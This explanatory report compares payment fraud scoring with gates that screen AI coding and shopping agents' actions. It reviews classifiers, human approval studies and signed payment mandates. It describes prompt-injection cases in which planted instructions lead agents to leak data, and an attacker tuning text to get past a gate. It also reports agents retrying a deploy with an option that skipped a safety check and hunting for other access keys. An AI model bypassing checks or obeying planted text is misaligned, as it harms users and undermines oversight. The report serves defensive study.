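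Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database searches that resembled a common attack. The check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds and 23 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, about as fast as scoring a payment.

A gate that catches all 48 test attacks could still have a true miss rate of about 6%. Yuan and colleagues took their test attacks from documented techniques, and they acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants. The patterns mostly describe hostile input, but an honest mistake such as the delete command can look like ordinary work. The operator would need a separate policy to catch it.

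### Feedback from ToolSafe

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, TS-Guard, to check each tool call. It predicts whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action follows from a planted instruction, and whether the action is safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. During training, each of the three predictions counted for a third of its reward.

It was trained on 2,193 recorded steps and tested on 7,188 others from three collections. In the table, the middle rating counts as unsafe, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and number of safe steps.

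| Source of the steps | Main danger | Accuracy | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Malicious users | 84.8% | 3.0% | 46% |
| Agent Security Bench | Prompt injection | 95.0% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 91.7% | 10.5% | 7.4% |

TS-Guard was 84.8% accurate on AgentHarm even though it wrongly flagged almost half of the safe steps, because only 206 of the 731 steps were safe. Wrongly flagging even 4% of safe steps would be ten times auto mode's rate on ordinary work, though these collections contain much harder cases. Each check took TS-Guard 1.36 seconds on average, compared with 8.75 seconds for AGrail, an older system in which an agent does the checking.

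The agent receives TS-Guard's explanation and can then change its plan. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 56% to 1% and raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 27% to 43%. Stopping the task whenever TS-Guard found a problem prevented attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 21% of legitimate tasks. The explanation seems to help more than a safety rating alone, since in another test 7% of attacks succeeded when the agent received the full explanation and 26% when it received only the rating.

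Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, which tested ToolSafe with newer agents on Agent Security Bench. With Kimi 2.5 as the agent, only 3% of hidden injections succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 58% without a guard. The researchers' own guard, which can tell the agent to proceed, refuse or revise its plan, let 8% of attacks succeed and kept completion at 75%. They had an interest in showing that their guard was better, but the drop from 58% to 10% with ToolSafe suggests that feedback alone doesn't guarantee that an agent recovers and finishes its task.

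### Graded escalation in SafeHarness

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines quick rules with slower models. The rules give each action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files involved. The system allows actions that score below 0.3 and blocks those that score 0.7 or more. Deleting a whole database scores 0.95, so the rules would block it even if the user had asked for it.

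A language model labels the actions in between as safe, unsafe or uncertain. For uncertain actions, a further check tests whether the action came from the user's request or from a planted instruction. If the check finds a planted instruction, the system blocks the action, restores the last saved state and takes away the agent's most destructive tools. After further attacks, the system takes away more tools, until the agent can only read. After five safe actions in a row, the agent gets one class of tools back.

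If more than 30% of the agent's last 20 actions caused an alarm, the system sends every new action to the language model, however low its rule score. The system thus combines a monitor of past behaviour with a gate.

Lin and colleagues tested the system with simulated tools on 200 tasks, each run normally and under five kinds of attack. For a simple agent built on the model DeepSeek-Chat, the share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 51% to 29%. The share that produced a meaningful response fell from 95% to 94%, but a refusal can count as meaningful. The researchers describe the delay as negligible for most safe actions, because these pass on the rule score alone. Doubtful actions need one or two extra calls to a language model.

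Much of the benefit may not require the gate, since adding a safety policy to the agent's instructions alone reduced unsafe runs to 41%, nearly half of the full system's improvement. The 29% figure may also be too low, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, judged doubtful actions at the gate and graded the finished runs. If it wrongly judged an action safe at the gate, it could easily repeat the mistake when grading.

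## What happens when people approve agent actions

Most gates rely on a person at some point. Auto mode escalates to the user after repeated refusals, and without it Claude Code users approve commands themselves. A person is useful as a step-up reviewer only if they refuse harmful actions much more often than harmless ones.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a fictional environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

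| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Having the testers review the commands that auto mode missed would have helped little, because they refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5%. Giving them the final say over auto mode's blocks would have let 800 of the 937 blocked commands run. However, the testers did not know that a classifier had flagged these commands, and a warning might have changed some of their decisions.

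Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop could come from fatigue, the obvious explanation, or from differences between testers. Unless the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused ordinary commands. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of commands. If the testers did the same, late in a session they would have been only 1.7 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. A refusal would then be about half a nat of evidence that a command was dangerous, and an approval would be very little evidence that it was safe.

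The made-up environment probably lowered the testers' score. They had no code of their own to lose, and a sensible tester might approve a dangerous command because it couldn't hurt anyone. A developer working with the company's live database has more reason to read the prompt. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than a deletion in the middle of a database cleanup. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to how people review when little is at stake, and may be far off for an engineer deliberately checking a risky change.

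These commands were also easier for auto mode to catch because they were obviously dangerous. Auto mode missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real cases in which an agent overreached, and a far higher share when the user's request was ambiguous.

### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention. But the rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, as assumed earlier, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.99%. Real users refuse about 300 in 10,000, so nearly all their refusals must have other causes, such as disliking the agent's approach.

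The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject plans more often than other requests because a plan comes only once per task, because it describes the whole approach, or because it arrives before the agent has done anything. Rejecting a plan can also just mean asking for a better one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers revise plans with their agents to avoid pitfalls.

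Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had a rule that was effectively equivalent, such as allowing anything written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Without an automatic gate, many people's agents would therefore act without review.

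Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. But 77% said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

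*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever is in that script. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these counts don't show how often review works.

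### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 on the harm and consent scales described earlier. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Production-level or worse harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

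Unlike in a randomised trial, users chose which sessions ran in auto mode, and they may have chosen based on risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review just as well as the classifier. The bias could also run the other way, because people leave auto mode running overnight on long jobs, which gives the agent more chances to go wrong.

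The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the two modes may be flagged at different rates. If auto mode sessions were 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Anthropic doesn't give the flag rates or the number of sessions behind the percentages.

Manual sessions may also include commands that ran without review because a user's own rules allowed them. If so, part of the gap comes from those rules rather than from people's judgment. The comparison is still useful because it covers real work with real consequences and its result is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show how much harm a user would avoid by switching to auto mode.

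### Bad reviewers or too many prompts

People may be bad at judging agents' actions in general, or they may do badly only when they have to judge hundreds of trivial ones, and would do well if they saw only a few. The experiment gives some support to the first explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. But independent studies with fewer prompts had better results.

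In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones and still allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They spent about 8 seconds on each prompt.

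These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they saw only a few prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. The actions were also milder, so approving one was not always a mistake. For example, some participants may have been happy to get a $25 airport lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

In a second group, a model approved 8 of the harmless actions and left people to review the other 10 actions, including all 7 that overreached. Although this filter was close to ideal, people blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions. The prompts were worded as before and didn't mention that a model had flagged the action. Sending people fewer prompts may therefore achieve little unless the prompts also explain what is wrong. Alternatively, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting them to 10 would make no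 difference.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the information in the prompt. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

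| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Everyone saw the same number of requests, so fatigue can't explain the differences between the groups. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance because each group had only 20 people.

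People also catch more problems when checking is easy. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd when the sole warning was a static notice, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them. The alert raised the figure from 10% to 50% in a search task, where checking was easy, but only from 8% to 15% in a travel-planning task, which took more checking. Technical experts did no better than other people.

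*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that passed the checks, while feeling confident they had looked properly. A clearer display can make this overconfidence worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

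Supervision can work well when people have a clear idea of what the agent should do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervision made them less likely to fall for the trick, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected.

Fatigue does affect approvals, but these studies suggest that missing information matters at least as much. None of them reproduces a developer's normal day, in which thousands of harmless requests may come before a dangerous one.

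### How many prompts a person would see

The number of prompts per hour is

prompts = agents × actions per agent × share sent to a person

Suppose each agent proposes a checkable action every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. According to Vorwerck, one engineer at the self-driving company Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once. The last column allows 33 seconds per prompt, the median time for consequence prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study.

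| Share sent to a person | Prompts per hour, one agent | Prompts per hour, four agents | Reading time per hour, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 120 | 480 | 4.4 hours |
| 8.5% (auto mode's first stage) | 10 | 41 | 22 minutes |
| 0.4% (both stages) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 minute |

A person who must approve every action would have 4.4 hours of reading to do in an hour, so they have to skim. Even with one agent, they would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes. The workload in the middle row is possible but would take more than a third of the working day. OpenAI's sandbox, which sends about 7% of actions to a reviewer, would produce a similar load if the reviewer were a person. So would a prototype at Nuro that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to somebody on Slack.

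The flag rate also determines how often a person should refuse a prompt. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a person who sees every action should refuse 1 prompt in 10,000. That rises to about 1 in 900 if the person sees only the actions flagged by auto mode's first stage, and to about 1 in 50 if they see only those flagged by both stages, but more of the dangerous actions then run without a person seeing them.

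In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with a reviewer whose accuracy is perfect for the first C reviews, then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With C set to 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this decline by hiding one harmful request among dozens of dull ones. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows that more review can let more dangerous actions through, but not at what point this happens with real people.

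### What a useful escalation needs

Suppose the gate escalates the delete command and shows the developer only the command's text. Like a deceived bank customer, a developer who shares the agent's mistake about the address would approve the command, even after reading it slowly. The developer would very probably refuse if the gate looked up the address and showed this message: "This will delete all 48,000 orders from the live database. You asked for a tidy-up of the test database." These facts have to come from the gate's own lookup, not from the agent.

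The person asked to approve an action may not be the best person to judge it. A developer new to the project might not know what a table is for, while a colleague who changed the relevant setting last week would recognise the problem at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the work, and dropping productivity targets that give them a reason to approve actions without looking closely.

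Reviewers also need time, and the agent can work on something else while it waits. Zhong and colleagues go further by letting an agent change files in a staging area, where the user reviews all the changes together before any become permanent. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. Staging can't undo a leak, so their system still requires the user's approval before the agent reads a sensitive file.

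An operator who relies on human review should also test it. Real dangers are too rare to show how often reviewers miss them, but the operator can plant an occasional fake one, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If each reviewer on a team of ten saw one planted prompt a week, the operator would have about 500 results in a year, enough to distinguish a team that catches 14% from one that catches 60%.

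Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes to live infrastructure by hand. This fits with the experiment if carefully reviewing a few important changes differs from clicking through prompts, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much such reviewers catch. Kunsman's method of switching auto mode off and checking each call by hand also gives up the classifier's judgment. For the riskiest changes, requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would be safer, because either could then block an action the other would approve.

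## Where the comparison between payments and agent actions holds and where it fails

Banks score payments, limit how many good ones they refuse and send doubtful ones for a further check. The argument for treating agents' actions the same way has six premises:

1. The decision has to come before the payment or action takes effect.
2. Harm is rare, and false alarms are costly.
3. Past cases show the scorer what harm looks like.
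4. A wrong approval costs a limited sum, most of which somebody can recover.
5. The inputs are uniform enough to score.
6. One network sees enough traffic to learn from all its users.

Not every method for screening payments needs all six. The formula for precision needs only a base rate and two error rates, so it works for any check. A scorer trained on past cases also needs labels, uniform inputs and plenty of traffic. Stripe's random sampling of suspicious payments also depends on losses being limited.

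### Deciding in advance about rare harm

Deciding before execution matters even more for agent actions than for payments. A shop that becomes suspicious an hour after a card payment can still cancel the order before it ships, but once an agent has deleted the shop's order records, they are gone unless there is a backup.

Harmful agent actions, like fraudulent payments, are probably rare, but nobody seems to have published a base rate for them. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 harmful cases, and so about 960,000 labelled actions. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take 8,000 hours. An operator could save most of this time by checking a larger share of the suspicious-looking actions and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as Stripe does. Stripe has to let some fraud through to get its labels, whereas a reviewer can often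 judge a blocked command from the record without running it.

A false alarm usually does less harm when it blocks an agent's action than when it blocks a payment to a shop, because the agent can try something else. But one false block can hold up a whole night's unattended work.

### Too few harmful examples

Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreaching to test its gate on. For each one, Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody had to capture and label the attempt. Worldline's payments include about 400 frauds a day, or 52 in roughly three hours, although the labels arrive late.

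The worst harms have the fewest examples, and a company may have no examples of an agent leaking all its source code. Examples also go out of date when a vendor replaces the model, because the new one may make different mistakes. Developers can invent cases, as Anthropic did with 1,000 made-up data leaks, but these include only dangers that somebody has thought of.

A gate built on a language model needs fewer examples than a fraud model does. BBVA's random forest learned to detect fraud entirely from labelled payments. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about databases and leaked keys, and Anthropic also gives it written rules, so it can recognise a kind of disaster that has never happened to the company.

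The shortage hurts measurement more, because 52 cases are too few to show whether a new set of rules slightly improves the gate.

### Losses without a ceiling

A payment request includes the amount, so a bank can multiply it by the chance of fraud to get the expected loss. An agent action such as `DELETE FROM orders` doesn't include a comparable figure, so the gate has to estimate the loss as well as the probability. For the worst actions, the loss may have no clear upper limit.

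Banks can also rely on averages. An issuer that misses about 1,000 frauds a year at $100 each loses about $100,000, and that total varies by chance by only about 3% from year to year. A company with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million disaster has the same expected loss, but each year it loses either nothing or $10 million, and it may go bankrupt before its losses average out.

The difference in losses is smaller in ordinary cases. Most agent mistakes waste a few minutes, while a scam victim can lose their life savings in one transfer. Backups, delayed deletion and narrow access also make the losses agents cause more like those from card payments. The comparison still fails for a leaked customer list, because the leak can't be reversed.

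### Commands are less uniform than payments

Each payment has the same basic fields, and an amount of €900 means the same thing at every shop. An agent, however, can delete every row of a table with a database command, a Python program or a script that it wrote earlier. A risk model trained on the wording of one might miss the others.

Anthropic deals with this by telling its classifier to judge an action's real effect. If Claude writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the commands inside. It also evaluates the full shell command when a Python script assembles one from pieces. Reading code this way takes longer than a calculation on fixed fields, and the classifier can misread it.

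An agent's history is also harder to summarise than a cardholder's. A bank can store a card's average purchase amount, but shell commands can't be averaged that way. The gate can count deletions or record which databases the agent has used before, but only if someone has decided that those are worth tracking.

A developer can make an agent's actions more uniform by giving it narrow tools. Requests to a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an amount are much like payments, and a gate could score them similarly. But the agent can then do only what the tools allow, so this approach suits customer service better than open-ended programming.

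### Learning from other companies' traffic

According to Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout*, the company's fraud models learn from more than $1.9 trillion of payments a year and blocked $110 billion of fraud in 2025. A warning about a stolen card is useful to every shop because the card number is the same everywhere.

Large AI companies have plenty of traffic too. Anthropic, for example, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for break-ins. But traffic without known outcomes is poor training data for a risk model, and a company whose agent deletes a table has no routine reason to report it to the agent's developer. Customers may also refuse to share their data.

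Companies can learn less from each other's agent actions than from each other's payments. The address of one company's live database, for example, doesn't help another company's gate spot risky actions. General patterns still apply across companies. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A gate at any company could be trained to block such retries.

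Anthropic keeps the log private and has published only examples from it. Fraud researchers have a similar problem. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that confidentiality stops them from sharing results. A card network can still learn from all its members' payments without publishing anything, because the payments pass through it, but no single network carries the actions of agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

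### What a gate can do that a bank can't

A gate on agent actions can usually take longer than a fraud check on payments. Some of Feedzai's clients need a fraud score within 200 milliseconds, while a coding agent can wait two seconds for a check. At 120 checked actions an hour, the agent waits a total of four minutes. Two seconds is often enough to look up an address, count the rows in a table and query a language model.

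The gate can also request a safer version of the same action. Instead of deleting the orders table, the agent could rename it, which keeps the data. If the database turned out to be live, renaming would still interrupt the shop, but somebody could reverse it in seconds.

Letting an agent retry after a block gives a dangerous command another chance to get through. If the gate misses 17% of such commands and the agent submits three versions of one, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%. That figure assumes independent decisions. Decisions on three versions of one command are probably correlated, which would make the chance lower, but the risk is still a good reason to limit retries, as auto mode does.

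Testing is also easier with agents. A developer can put an agent in the same situation 1,000 times, change the user's request or the name of the database, and count how often the agent goes wrong and how often the gate detects it, whereas a bank can't rerun a real theft with one detail changed. The results are reliable only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use.

Finally, the gate can test some actions before allowing them. It could run the delete command on a recent copy of the database and find that 48,000 rows disappear. Many databases can also run a command inside a transaction and then roll it back, which gives the same count without keeping the change. On a live system, this can briefly delay other users, and it won't stop an email that the change triggers.

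Rehearsing a payment would reveal much less about its risk than rehearsing an agent's action. A €900 purchase does the same thing whether the buyer is a thief or the cardholder, so the bank has to find out who is buying. A rehearsal can show what a deletion command does, which largely determines the harm, but not whether the user wanted the deletion.

### Thieves, mistakes and planted instructions

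A fraudster who wants to learn how a bank's model works can try purchases on stolen cards and see which the bank approves. Lunghi and colleagues describe several obstacles to this. Every card costs money, and the bank may block it after a few attempts. An approval doesn't prove the purchase escaped detection, because an investigator may block the card later. The model also uses facts the fraudster can't see, such as how much fraud a particular payment terminal has had lately. With unlimited cards, a fraudster could use each one once and avoid much of this difficulty.

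An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to get past the gate, so catching one mistake doesn't make the next one harder to catch. However, its actions may look more ordinary than a thief's. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent couldn't log in to a service and started searching the machine's settings for other access keys. It was trying to finish its task, and a programmer might look in the same places.

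Attackers who plant instructions in web pages or files are more like fraudsters, but they face fewer obstacles. They can install a coding agent on their own computer and test different texts until one gets past the gate. They need no stolen cards for this, and they see each result immediately. But they don't know what the victim will ask the agent to do or what is on the victim's machine. The developer can run the same tests and improve the gate for all its customers.

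Copies of one model can all make the same error without an attacker causing it. Suppose ten million tasks a day use the same model, and it misreads a phrase that appears in one task in 100,000. It could make the same mistake 100 times a day at otherwise unrelated companies. In payment fraud, a hundred thieves would each have to learn a new trick. However, one correction to the model can fix every copy, whereas arresting one thief doesn't stop the others.

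The gate may also make the same mistake as the agent, especially if both use similar models and read too much into a request such as "clean up the PR". A lookup or fixed rule is less likely to repeat that mistake than a second language model is.

Anthropic lists another cause of dangerous actions, a model that pursues its own goal, though the company said in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. Such a model would be the closest equivalent of a fraudster, because it could deliberately adapt to the gate. Error rates measured on honest mistakes would then be a poor guide to how well the gate would stop it.

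### Who pays for a mistake

An issuer that bears fraud losses and earns fees on good payments has an incentive to tune its threshold carefully, because it loses money both when it misses fraud and when it refuses good payments. That incentive weakens when customers bear the fraud losses, as with European credit transfers.

Refunds also give cardholders a reason to report fraud. Without them, banks would probably get far fewer labels to train their models on.

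No chargeback process exists for a deleted table, so the company that owned the data bears the loss unless a contract or a court makes somebody else pay. Yet the agent's developer often writes the gate's default rules. If the developer bears 10% of the cost of wrong blocks, because they annoy customers, but only 1% of the cost of disasters, its best threshold for blocking is about ten times as high as its customers'. If a wrong block costs $50 and a disaster costs $1,000,000, the developer would block only actions with more than a 0.05% chance of harm, while the customer would want a threshold of 0.005%.

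Reputation narrows this gap, since a developer can lose many customers after a widely reported disaster. A company that builds agents and also uses them on its own systems has a stronger reason to get the balance right. But some of the harm may still fall on outsiders who have no say in the threshold, such as the police force that received Claude's false tip or the people on a leaked customer list.

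### When an agent starts the payment

A shopping agent's purchase is both an agent action and a payment. A user might tell an agent, "Buy these shoes when the price drops below $100", and then go to bed. The agent uses the right card and an honest shop, so the payment may look normal even if the agent buys the wrong shoes.

The usual signs of fraud also become harder to interpret when agents make purchases. A purchase at 3:10 a.m. is suspicious for a shopper who normally buys in the afternoon, but not for an agent waiting for a price to drop. Six cards used on one phone suggest theft, but one company's servers may legitimately use thousands of cards because they run shopping agents for that many cardholders.

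Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, partly because shops' defences against bots can block legitimate agents. An approved agent identifies itself by adding a digital signature to each request. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The request can also include the agent's reason for visiting, signs that the shop already knows the customer, and payment details.

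Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says a valid signature shows that the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* also says the shop can verify that the agent has the user's permission. But the agent makes the signature itself, so an approved agent misled by a planted instruction can sign a purchase the user never wanted.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) takes the opposite approach and treats the agent as a possible attacker. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* gives the reason: preventing prompt injection is infeasible with current agents. The protocol therefore relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has allowed. For the shoes, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly like this:

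1. The agent drafts the limits, such as the product, the shop and a maximum price.
2. A trusted screen, which runs on ordinary code and not a language model, shows these limits to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed result is called an open mandate. It names the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the price drops, the shop sends the agent a signed description of the order.
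4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact order.
5. The shop checks the order against the user's limits. The wallet or other service that holds the card details checks the payment, then releases a credential for it.

Ordinary code does the checking, and every limit has to pass:

allow = valid signatures AND limit 1 AND limit 2 AND … AND limit n

The checking program treats any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. This test is simpler than a risk score because it needs no data on past fraud, no base rate and no score threshold. A price of $120 exceeds a $100 limit whatever other customers do.

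AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits that can be placed on an agent's purchases, including allowed shops, a price range, a total budget and how often the agent may buy. In its example, the user permits the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop within an hour.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes Verifiable Intent, a related format that Mastercard and Google developed. It links three signed records: one that ties the user to a card, one with the user's instructions, and one with the agent's final purchase. The last record is valid for only about five minutes. The format was still a draft in April 2026. Mastercard and Google have since given it and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes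 AP2 as the way to state what the user allowed and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it.

### What the mandates leave to the risk score

A signed spending limit doesn't block bad purchases that fall within it. If the user names no shop, a misled agent could spend $99 on worthless shoes from a criminal's website, and every check would pass. AP2's designers accept this and aim only to cap the loss.

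Some instructions are hard to turn into limits. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives the example of a request to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Software can enforce the price and the shop, but the draft treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. AP2 can restrict a purchase to particular product numbers, which works if the user has already chosen the racket.

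The cap can also fail if an agent uses one mandate several times. A misled agent with permission to spend $100 could sign $100 orders at five shops at once and spend $500. AP2 forbids this, but the rule does little to stop an agent that no longer follows its instructions. The protocol suggests having ordinary code control the agent's signing key. It allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to.

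A mandate also cannot show that the user understood it. A criminal can talk someone into approving a purchase on a trusted screen as easily as in a banking app, and people who approve many mandates may stop reading them.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's agent signature | An approved agent sent the request | Whether planted text misled the agent |
| Signed mandate | The purchase is within limits the user approved | Whether it is a sensible or honest purchase |
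| Risk score | How much the payment resembles past fraud | What the user asked for |

Payment companies are therefore keeping their risk scores. An AP2 mandate has an optional field for risk signals, and the issuer can still ask the user for further proof through 3-D Secure. According to another page of the AP2 documentation, the agent's identity is a new signal for fraud systems, and existing systems can use the mandate as extra data. In September 2026 Mastercard added risk services to its programme for agent payments, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026). *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

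Who pays when a purchase is disputed is still undecided. A mandate could help because it records what the user approved, but AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave the rules for disputes to others. If an agent buys the wrong racket for $250, the signatures may prove that the purchase was within the limit without settling whether the user, the shop or the agent's developer should bear the cost.

Many banks may not have this evidence yet. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on an industry conference that November. Sataua (2026) found in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that shoppers are hesitant to let agents spend their money. The protocol documents describe designs but give no figures on how much fraud or how many wrong purchases those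 designs prevent.

### Signed limits for other actions

Payments by agents keep most of the advantages of ordinary payments: a stated amount, standard fields and somebody who will complain about a wrong charge. Deleting a database has none of these, but a mandate could still authorize it. AP2's documentation says its method of authorizing agents could apply beyond payments.

For the tidy-up, the developer could sign a mandate that lets the agent delete data in the test database for the next hour. The database server, like the shop, would require the mandate before running a deletion. The live server would reject the deletion because the mandate names a different database, even though the agent had mistaken the live database for the test copy and its command looked harmless.

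Yang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, since adding one sentence about the limits cut the miss rate of Claude Code's gate from 67% to 8%. A mandate would go further, because a program could enforce the limit without needing a language model to interpret it.

Mandates would work only for limits that somebody can state in advance and a program can check, such as "only the test database". A program can't check an instruction like "Tidy up, but keep anything we might need", so a gate would still have to judge whether the developer meant the agent to empty the whole table. Every server the agent can reach would also have to check mandates, including old ones that nobody has updated for years.
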